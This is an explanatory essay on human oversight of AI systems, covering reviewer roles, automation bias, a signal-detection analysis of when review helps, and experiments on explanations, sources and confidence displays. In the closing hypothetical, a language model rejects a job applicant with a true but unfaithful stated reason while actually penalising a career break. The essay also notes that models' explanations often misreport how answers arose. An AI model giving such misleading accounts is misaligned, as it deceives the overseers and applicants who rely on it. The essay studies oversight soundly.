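# How Human Oversight of AI Depends on Transparency, the Type of System and Overseer, and Training

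## What human oversight is and how its usefulness is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of making people responsible for watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Legislators and companies call for it where a system's mistakes could hurt someone, such as in medicine and hiring. Psychologists and engineers have studied the underlying problem for decades in people who supervise automatic equipment in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories.

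In a typical hospital case, an AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head for bleeding inside the skull, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the scan with those marks in view and accepts or overrides the tool's finding. This radiologist is a reviewer, an overseer who checks individual outputs and can change or stop them. A senior radiologist in the same hospital later goes through the stored diagnoses to find out where the tool and its users went wrong. This second radiologist is an auditor, an overseer who examines a system or an organisation as a whole, against stated criteria and apart from its daily operation. The reviewer sees one case at a time but can still help that patient, whereas the auditor sees patterns across many cases but can only protect future patients.

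*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The paper treats oversight as a role that one person can combine with other roles. The radiologist uses the tool to reach a diagnosis and oversees it at the same time. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that under the European Union's AI Act, the overseer of a system that advises professionals will typically be its user.

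### The definition and its three aims

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. A nurse who happens to notice an odd reading is not providing oversight in this sense, because the role must be assigned, prepared for and built into the organisation. Nor is someone who watches a dashboard but has no power to change anything. Interventions can include correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or having the developers retrain the system.

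Oversight is effective, on this definition, to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Gaube and colleagues name three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. This takes enough awareness of the situation to assume control safely.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
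- Synergy: a person rejects bad outputs and lets good ones stand, up to the point where person and system together do better than either does alone.

The difference between error detection and synergy matters when measuring the success of oversight. A radiologist who catches half of an AI tool's mistakes has detected errors, but if the radiologist also overrules an equal number of correct readings, patients as a group gain nothing. For oversight to be useful, the system and its overseer together must at least cause less harm, or make fewer errors, than the system alone. Synergy also requires the pair to outperform the unaided person.

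Oversight can fail even the minimum test. A technology briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2025) warned that including a human is unlikely by itself to keep a system from harming people, and that an organisation should not use the human to deflect accountability. People also bring their own errors and biases. Gaube and colleagues regard an illusion of control as the most critical failure, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

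### Four conditions an overseer has to meet

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk. They reason that a human can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the human knows of both the risk and the action, the human can carry out the action, and the human wants to.

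Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option. A button that would halt a whole production line is a real option, though an unattractive one. For Gaube and colleagues, effort, delay and damage to reputation would also affect whether anyone presses it.

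Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, which risks are near, what one could do about them and what the results would be. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sleep deprivation undermines it, and a badly designed job can too. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts off, the oversight fails even though nobody has behaved badly. Fitting intentions are the will to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admission system and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control but makes matters worse because of bad intentions.

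On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for an outcome, and oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. A hospital therefore cannot make a radiologist answerable for an AI tool's mistakes by job title alone. If the software offers no override, or the shift leaves no time to look at the scan, the radiologist is not responsible in this sense, even if their contract assigns them responsibility.

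Discussion of how to improve oversight centers on transparency and training. Transparency means that true and relevant information about a system, its outputs and its records is available to the overseer, while training prepares the overseer. Sterz and colleagues map sixteen factors, including these two, onto the four conditions. In their mapping, transparency and training differ in which conditions they affect.

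| Condition | What transparency adds | What training adds | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Nothing directly | Skill in using the controls | Working controls, authority, time to act |
| Epistemic access | Understandable systems, readable inputs and outputs, log files | Practice in recognising errors | Time to look, a manageable number of outputs |
| Self-control | Nothing directly | Earlier notice of one's own lapses of attention | Rest, a job that holds attention |
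| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly | Knowledge of what the role demands | Motivation, duties that do not conflict |

Training looks like the stronger remedy, since Sterz and colleagues allow that it could "in principle" serve all four conditions. That qualification matters because they based their mapping on reasoning from earlier research, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. A course can teach a radiologist to use an override quickly, but only if the system has one. Training also cannot remove a conflict of roles. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings. When the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager may neglect the second duty despite fully understanding both.

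Transparency helps only with epistemic access, and does not guarantee it. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A log file or a confidence estimate makes information available, but the overseer can still miss it on a crowded screen or misinterpret it because of prior beliefs about the tool. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments on AI-supported information extraction, in which the performance of people checking the results changed with both what they learned before the task and the design of the information they saw during it. Results for explanations, meaning information presented as the reason for a particular output, are less consistent.

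### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, works against three of the four conditions: epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the radiologist overlooks a bleed because the tool did not mark it. In an error of commission, the radiologist reports a bleed because the tool marked one, although a careful look at the scan would have shown none.

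Teachers who use software that claims to detect AI-written text are in a similar position. They cannot watch a student write, and a reading such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* treats such a number as a possible anchor, which pulls the teacher's judgment towards it before the teacher has read the essay closely, even when the teacher knows that detectors make mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe the same effect in court, where a judge who sees that a system rates a defendant as likely to reoffend becomes selectively aware of evidence that fits the rating. One countermeasure is to show reviewers the system's output only after they have formed their own view. A related one, making people think about a case for some time before they decide, seems to weaken the anchor, but users accept the system less.

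The bias is especially likely with a reliable system. If a tool is nearly always right, it is rational to focus elsewhere, and the habit grows stronger as long as nothing bad happens. The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called this "learned carelessness". Overseers therefore tend to be least vigilant where errors are rare, and rare errors are already hard to catch.

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment over an algorithm's even after the algorithm has proved more accurate, and researchers have found it in both experts and lay people. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, discusses both tendencies and notes that there is currently no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are. Telling overseers to be more critical of the system would reduce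 automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so one has to track both kinds of mistake to tell whether an overseer has improved.

### Signal detection theory

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to assess human oversight. The theory describes decisions that people make on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or whether a defendant is guilty. When an overseer looks for errors, the signal is a wrong output and the response is to reject it.

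A reviewer can reject a wrong output (a hit), accept a wrong output (a miss), reject a right output (a false alarm) or accept a right output. Two proportions are enough to describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Behind these proportions the theory assumes an inner scale. Each output gives the reviewer an impression, of varying strength, that something is off. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so a wrong output sometimes looks fine and a right one sometimes looks odd. In the simplest version both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. The reviewer sets a response criterion, the strength of impression at which they reject. The further apart the two curves lie, the better the reviewer can tell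 wrong outputs from right ones, and the distance between their centres, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). Two formulas recover both quantities from the observed rates, as Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia article, sets out:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The measure c gives the position of the criterion. It is zero when the criterion lies midway between the curves, positive when the reviewer rejects only on strong evidence, and negative when the reviewer rejects readily.

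Wixted uses a memory test to show why d′ is more informative than simple accuracy. One person recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims to recognise 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%, but d′ is about 2.0 for both, so they discriminate about equally well. They differ in c, which is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second, who needs less evidence to say "old". The percentage of correct answers mixes the ability to discriminate with the readiness to respond.

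The distinction between sensitivity (d′) and response criterion matters when choosing a remedy. Instructions, incentives and time pressure can shift an overseer's criterion without improving their ability to spot errors. Information that helps an overseer tell good outputs from bad ones should raise d′, as should practice on real errors. Langer and colleagues list features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either quantity. They also extend the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting hits. In the related field of discrimination research, Jakob and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, have begun to measure people's sensitivity and response bias, which earlier researchers had mostly speculated about.

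In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) report an experiment in which measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the effect of AI recommendations. They showed 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present, a task meant to resemble a forensic analyst's search for a match. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′). However, people who received a plain recommendation declared a theme present on less evidence than people who worked alone (their criterion, c, was 0.19 lower). The difference for those who explored without a recommendation was small and not significant (0.09). Greater knowledge of the task was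 associated with higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices, but their evidence is weak for so broad a claim. Their participants were lay people who differed in task knowledge, and each judged only 20 sets, ten in a training phase and ten in a test. Wixted warns that with too few trials, many people end up with rates of 0% or 100%, for which d′ cannot be calculated without a correction. A "hit" in this experiment also means finding a theme, whereas for an overseer it means catching a system error. The experiment shows that advice can move a person's threshold without changing their accuracy, but it is only indirect evidence about error detection.

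### A worked example

The base rate of errors, or how often the system is wrong, determines whether a given overseer helps. Neither d′ nor c depends on this rate.

In a yes/no task with 1,000 cases, such as judging whether a scan shows a bleed, a reviewer might reject 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.90 and a c of about 0.70, which indicate fair discrimination and a lean towards accepting. Because there are only two possible answers, each rejection either corrects a wrong output or makes a right one wrong.

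If the system errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, it produces 50 wrong outputs and 950 right ones. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong outputs and misses 20, but also overturns 5% of the right ones, adding an average of 47.5 errors. After review, 67.5 errors remain, compared with 50 from the system alone. If the system instead errs in 20% of cases, the same reviewer misses 80 of the 200 wrong outputs and spoils 40 of the 800 right ones, so errors fall from 200 to 120.

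| System's error rate | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors without review | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 50 | 20 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 50 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |

The bottom row shows what better material or better training might do. If the reviewer comes to reject 80% of wrong outputs and only 1% of right ones, the errors of the more accurate system fall from 50 to 19.5. The reviewer's d′ rises from 1.90 to 3.17 while c hardly moves (0.74), so nearly all of the gain is in discrimination. Most of the improvement comes from false alarms, which drop from 47.5 to 9.5. If training only taught the reviewer to catch more errors and left the 5% of needless rejections in place, even a reviewer who caught every wrong output would leave 47.5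 errors, barely fewer than the 50 of the system alone.

The reviewer would have trouble noticing any of this. With the system that errs in 5% of cases, the original reviewer makes 77.5 rejections, of which 30 are justified. With the system that errs in 20%, the same habits produce 160 rejections, of which 120 are justified. A colleague who looked only at the rejections would conclude that the reviewer meddles with the first system and uses sound judgment with the second.

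### The break-even condition

The general rule takes two lines of algebra. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Per case, review removes *H* × *p* errors and adds *F* × (1 − *p*). Review reduces errors when the first quantity is larger than the second, and dividing both sides by *F* × *p* gives

*H* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is right, and review helps only if the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate exceeds those odds. For the original reviewer, the ratio is 60/5, or 12. Review therefore does harm if the system errs in 5% of cases, where the odds of being right are 19 to 1, but helps if it errs in 20%, where the odds are 4 to 1. Equivalently, review helps only when the error rate is above *F* / (*H* + *F*), which is 7.7% for the original reviewer and 1.2% for the improved one.

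Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a clinical test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than a clinician could reach from the base rates alone. Similarly, a human reviewer of an AI system is useful only if the reviewed decisions are correct more often than the system's own. Meehl and Rosen also complained that reports on tests almost never gave the base rates, which made the tests' efficiency hard or impossible to judge. An organisation has the same problem judging its reviewers if it knows how often they override a system but not how often the system is wrong.

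Sterz and colleagues describe an irony: developers often build a system because it outperforms the experts, who then end up overseeing it. The condition quantifies this problem. If the system errs in one case out of a hundred, the odds are 99 to 1, and even the improved reviewer, with a ratio of 80, makes results slightly worse, raising errors from 10 to 11.9 per 1,000 cases.

A reviewer can still improve on an accurate system by changing the criterion. Under the equal-width model, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 1.90 reviewing a system that errs in 5% of cases is a c of about 1.55. At that criterion, the reviewer would reject 27% of wrong outputs and 0.6% of right ones, leaving about 42 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 50. For the system that errs in 20% of cases, the best criterion is about 0.73, almost exactly the one the original reviewer already used. In theory, any reviewer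 with some ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones can pass the test by intervening rarely enough, although the gain may be too small to justify the reviewer's time.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a "sluggish" pattern suggested by earlier research, in which operators move their criterion towards the aid's verdict on each trial, but by less than they should. A reviewer who overrules a very accurate system as readily as a mediocre one fits this pattern. The designer's settings also interact with the reviewer's. *Systems with Human Monitors*, an early analysis of a person checking an automatic monitor, found that the threshold at which the machine performs best alone is not the one at which the machine and the person perform best together.

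### What the condition assumes

In a yes/no task, rejecting an output flips the answer, but few real tasks work this way. A reviewer who rejects a wrong treatment plan may write another wrong one, and a reviewer who rejects a sound plan may replace it with an equally sound one. In such tasks, the usefulness of oversight depends on the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer repairs and the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. If the original reviewer repaired only half of the wrong outputs they rejected, the effective hit rate would be 30%, and the break-even error rate would rise from 7.7% to 14.3%.

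The count also treats all errors as equally bad. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that in a pharmacy, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could send a patient home with the wrong pills. Accounting for this difference means multiplying the odds on the right-hand side of the condition by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is twice as harmful, the original reviewer needs a ratio above 9.5 with the system that errs in 5% of cases. The reviewer's ratio is 12, so the review now does some good.

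Measuring the usefulness of oversight also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Experimenters know because they choose the cases. A hospital may find out from what later happens to the patient, and for a judgment of fairness the answer depends on the standard chosen. Error counts do not measure other purposes of oversight. Sterz and colleagues mention autonomy, accountability and liability among the objectives that could replace risk reduction, and an organisation might keep a reviewer for those reasons even if decisions become somewhat less accurate.

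The weakest assumption is that the reviewer's rates stay the same when the system changes. Research on automation bias suggests that they do not, because people search less when a system is reliable. The errors that remain in a good system may also be harder to spot. If the hit rate fell to 40% with the 5% system while the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the reviewer would leave 77.5 errors instead of 67.5. A reviewer who became more willing to accept the system's outputs, but could still tell correct ones from wrong ones equally well, would also raise fewer false alarms and could leave fewer errors than before. Whether complacency does harm depends on whether it changes the reviewer's willingness to accept outputs or their ability to judge them, and an experimenter cannot determine this from how often people followed the system's advice alone.

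## The material a reviewer sees with each output

The radiologist in the hospital case can compare the tool's finding with the scan itself. Many reviewers have less information. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the assigned category, but according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the display made it hard for them to judge whether the category was accurate. They saw the category but little substantive material, meaning information an overseer can use to tell a good output from a bad one.

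Along with the output, a designer can show the reviewer a confidence score (the system's estimate of the probability that the output is right), an explanation, evidence or sources for checking the output, the system's error rates in earlier tests, and instructions for use.

| Material | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bare output | Answers that look absurd or that the reviewer knows to be wrong | Plausible mistakes on matters the reviewer does not know |
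| Confidence score | Errors in cases of a kind the system often gets wrong | Confident mistakes, and cases unlike any in the tests |
| Explanation | Contradictions, faulty arithmetic, use of an irrelevant detail | A false reason that sounds right, a relevant fact left out |
| Evidence or sources | Claims that the source contradicts or does not contain | Mistakes in the source, sources nobody retrieved |
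| Known error rates | None directly, but they show which kinds of case need a closer look | Which particular output is wrong |
| Instructions for use | Use outside the intended purpose, known weak spots | Failures the provider did not foresee |

Explanations and sources give the reviewer something to check in the individual case. Scores, error rates and instructions mostly help the reviewer choose which cases to check, which can determine whether review helps at all. In the earlier worked example, the original reviewer (hit rate 60%, false alarm rate 5%) made the more accurate system worse. Suppose this system shows a trustworthy confidence score. It marks 800 outputs as 99% certain, of which 8 are wrong, and 200 as 79% certain, of which 42 are wrong. If the reviewer checks only the 200 doubtful outputs, they correct about 25 errors and spoil about 8 right outputs. This leaves about 33 errors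 instead of the system's 50, even though the reviewer is no better at spotting errors. If the score were meaningless and the 200 outputs contained only a proportional 10 errors, checking them would leave 53.5 errors.

### The argument for showing more

The usual argument for transparency is that reviewers let mistakes through because they cannot see how the system reached its output, so they will catch more if they see more. The conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

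1. The material is true to how the output arose.
2. The material bears on the errors that matter.
3. Checking the material costs less than redoing the task.
4. The reviewer has time and reason to check.

Material that misrepresents the system can mislead a reviewer, and accurate but irrelevant material takes up their attention. If checking an output takes as long as doing the task, the organisation saves nothing by using the system. Even the best material won't help a reviewer who lacks the time or motivation to use it.

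The EDPS briefing lists the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight as a flawed assumption. Its main reason is that tools that explain a model's outputs tend to clarify routine decisions and may not expose the model's limits in unusual cases, where a reviewer is needed most. A coherent explanation can even make a biased model look legitimate. The briefing cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

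The same briefing still asks developers to make decisions explainable and to show confidence scores and a clear rationale. The two positions are compatible if explanations are useful to have but unsafe to rely on. Experiments can test whether explanations help reviewers catch errors.

### Experiments with simpler systems

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested material that was certain to be an accurate account of how the output arose. In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model, a weighted sum of features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Those who saw a model with few features and visible weights were better at anticipating its predictions,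 but they did not follow the predictions more closely. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

Those mistakes came from odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. The weights showed correctly how the model had calculated a price, but they did not help the reviewer notice that the apartment was strange. This complicates another recommendation in the EDPS briefing, that organisations prefer inherently understandable models, such as decision trees, for high-stakes decisions. Such models may still be easier to audit or contest, but in this experiment understanding the model did not help reviewers catch its mistakes.

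*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from law school admission tests. The system's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which in signal detection theory is mostly a change in their threshold for accepting it.

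Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier work because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance in a difficult maze, where following a highlighted route is much quicker than finding the way, but made little difference in an easy maze, where participants could soon find the exit themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and participants who stood to earn more relied less on wrong advice.

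These results support the premises about effort and motive. However, a maze is a favourable case because anyone can see when a wrong route runs into a wall. A reviewer has no comparably clear way to see that a recommendation to refuse a loan or change a drug is wrong.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models produce fluent explanations on any subject without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preliminary study of how this affects people who have to decide whether an answer is right. Sixteen people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, asking it as much as they liked. Its first answer was wrong in 13 instances, and participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7.

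The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after reading a fictional language model's response to each one. Half the responses were wrong. The experimenters also varied whether a response came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. Participants could open the sources but were not to search the internet themselves.

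| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average over right and wrong answers, which were equally frequent. Explanations raised acceptance of both, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Based on these pooled rates, sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and hardly changed the threshold for rejecting, while explanations raised d′ by less than 0.2 and moved the threshold markedly towards acceptance. Among people who saw a wrong answer without sources, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation,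 compared with 28% if it had one.

The gains were small compared with accepting every answer, which is the comparison that matters for oversight. Accepting every answer would have been correct half of the time, and participants did less than three percentage points better even with sources alone, the best condition. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, explanation and sources together would beat sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, participants would decide correctly in 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone, while accepting everything would be correct in 90%.

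The experiment used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants with no other information accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. A reviewer who knows the subject would presumably do better.

The experimenters' method bears on the premise that the material must accurately reflect how the output arose. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, they asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. The resulting text argued for a given conclusion, though they found it similar in nature to what the model wrote when they simply asked the question. They took the sources from a different system, the search engine Perplexity, and attached them afterwards. The sources therefore had nothing to do with how the answer arose, yet they still helped. A source that contradicts an answer exposes the error regardless of what produced the answer.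 An explanation or a confidence score lacks this independence because it is the system's own report on itself.

Users tend to miss this difference. In the preliminary study, nine of the 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answer, some because the explanations went step by step and others because they cited sources. Three firmly disagreed. Research supports their doubt, since language models often give reasons that do not match how they produced the answer. Nobody can check whether the two match without access to the model's internals.

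Explanations with a visible flaw did help participants catch wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, the model answered yes and then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which simple division shows is roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. A model that contradicts itself less often would give reviewers fewer such clues.

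### Confidence scores and marked evidence

A language model can also express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. Participants agreed with the engine less often and answered more accurately when it prefaced its answers with first-person doubt. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The two phrasings carry about the same information, so part of the effect must come from tone. A provider could tune that tone to please customers, and the expressed doubt would then no longer track the risk of error.

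*Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022) tested how the design of the information shown to reviewers affects their ability to find errors. In the experiment, 187 people, mostly students, imagined that they worked in a personnel department where a new AI tool copied information from applicants' CVs into a database. Each participant checked 50 items from five CVs and marked those that were wrong. For half of the groups, the display coloured the place in the CV that each item came from, drew a line from there to the extracted item, and showed how certain the system was. These participants found 93.2% of the errors, and the others found 88.1%.

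The researchers also varied the system's accuracy. Participants found 93.8% of the errors when the system made 20 in 50 items, but only 87.7% when it made 5, as research on automation bias would suggest. Showing the items in batches of four to six instead of all at once reduced this drop. With the more accurate system, participants found 90.6% of errors with batches and 84.4% without.

The study's design limits what one can conclude from it. The coloured links and the certainty display appeared together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The certainty figure was also never misleading. It was low only for wrong items, so a participant could have found the errors by looking for low numbers without reading the CV. Braun and colleagues propose testing displays that mark wrong items in green.

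They also counted only the errors people found, not the correct items people marked as wrong. By the break-even condition, when a system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches 87.7% of its errors still lowers overall accuracy if they wrongly change more than 9.7% of its correct entries.

The task also suited the reviewers, because the correct answer was on the screen and checking meant comparing two pieces of text. Coloured links removed the only laborious step, finding the right place in the CV. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect material to help under these conditions. Braun and colleagues note that system accuracy had a different effect in a study where people judged images, which leave more room for interpretation.

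### What checking costs

Sources in the language model experiment were easy to open, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and 45 clicked every time they could. Those who clicked spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question and answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% for those who didn't. If clicking caused the whole difference, each additional correct answer took between nine and ten minutes of checking. The true figure may be higher, because people who click may be more careful in general. Even among those who opened a source, 63% agreed with a wrong answer.

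Payment may partly explain the low rate of source checking, since every participant received $3.75 regardless of how long they spent on sources. When participants in the preliminary study thought aloud while a researcher watched by video, they checked sources 64% of the time.

Professional reviewers often have less than a minute per case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked a language model's grades for 82 exam answers. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check each answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or, where they understood the system's weaknesses, to look for undeserved points.

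One of their main requests was for insight into what the system could do and how it decided. Faas and colleagues collected such needs but did not compare displays. Asking what the system can do makes sense, though, because the answer could save reviewers time. A table showing that the system grades definitions well and proofs badly would let a reviewer with 20 minutes spend them on the proofs. An explanation for each of the 82 grades would instead give the reviewer 82 more texts to read.

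Material can also lead reviewers to spend less time on a case than they should. *XGuardian* (2026) presents a system that detects cheating in first-person shooter games and explains its findings to human reviewers. In a small test by the system's own developers, four former reviewers judged six cases, some with the system's help. The system mainly saved time. Without it, reviewers spent longer on cases they felt less confident about, but with it they did not. The developers count this as a gain, but reviewers may have been using the extra time to work through their doubts. The test was too small to show whether they falsely accused more players as a result.

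### Reasons to check

In the experiments so far, people risked little by not checking. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), a talk by an engineer on the Duolingo English Test, describes an experiment with trained staff in a setting closer to real work. The test is an online exam that universities use for admission. A detector flags sessions in which the typing pattern suggests that the test taker is copying a text, and human proctors review the recording. The researchers added fake alerts that pointed to specific moments to old sessions without cheating, then mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary cases. The proctors upheld half of the fake alerts, even though they regularly scored above 90% on internal accuracy checks.

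Duolingo then changed the instructions but not the detector or the display. The new guidelines described alerts as preliminary and required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding one. In a second round, proctors rejected 71% of invented alerts, up from 50%. They could watch the video in both rounds, but the new guidelines gave them more reason to do so.

Part of the gain came from reviewers rejecting more alerts of every kind, including genuine ones, whose rejection rate rose from 9% to 13%. The new guidelines therefore reduce wrong decisions only if more than 16% of alerts are false, although an institution that considers a false accusation worse than a missed case of cheating would accept them even if fewer alerts were false. The two rounds took place one after the other, without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the gain.

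A proctor cannot tell from the published error rate whether alerts pass that 16% mark. Lee puts the detector's false-positive rate at 1%, which usually means that it flags 1% of honest sessions. If 20 of 1,000 test takers copy and the detector catches them all, it raises 20 genuine alerts and about 10 false ones, so about a third of the alerts are false. If 100 copy, only about 8% are. A proctor who reads "1%" as the chance that the alert on the screen is wrong will trust the alerts far too much in either case. The figure this reviewer most needs to see is the share of alerts that turn out to be false.

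Reviewers' motivation to check can also fade with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that explanations help only if using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and if users have an incentive to scrutinise. He reports from his own research, without giving figures, that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the guidance became wrong. If he is right, short experiments make every kind of material look more effective than it would be in prolonged use. Half of the participants in the language model experiment finished within about 15 minutes, which is too short for a habit of not checking to form.

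### A true fact and a false reason

Suppose a language model screens job applications and a recruiter reviews its rejections. The model rejects one applicant, clearly explaining that the job requires experience leading large projects and that this applicant has led only small ones. A coloured line links the claim about the applicant's experience to the relevant passage of the CV, so the recruiter would see at once if the model had invented it. The claim is true, but it is not the reason for the rejection. The model let through other applicants whose projects were just as small, and it rejected this one because of a two-year career break.

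The recruiter cannot discover this from the file. Every statement in the explanation matches its source, and the confidence score may be high because the model marks down career breaks consistently. A general error rate does not show whether the model misjudged this applicant, and it will not include this error if the developers calculated it by comparing the model with past hiring decisions that also penalised career breaks. Asking the model to explain itself again would probably only produce another fluent paragraph.

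Comparing the system's decisions on the same CV with and without the two-year break, keeping everything else unchanged, would expose the false reason. Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the recruiter would need to see how often the model accepts each version over many runs, for example 10% with the break and 60% without it. A list of accepted applicants whose projects were no larger than this applicant's would also cast doubt on the stated reason, though the recruiter would have to read a few more CVs.

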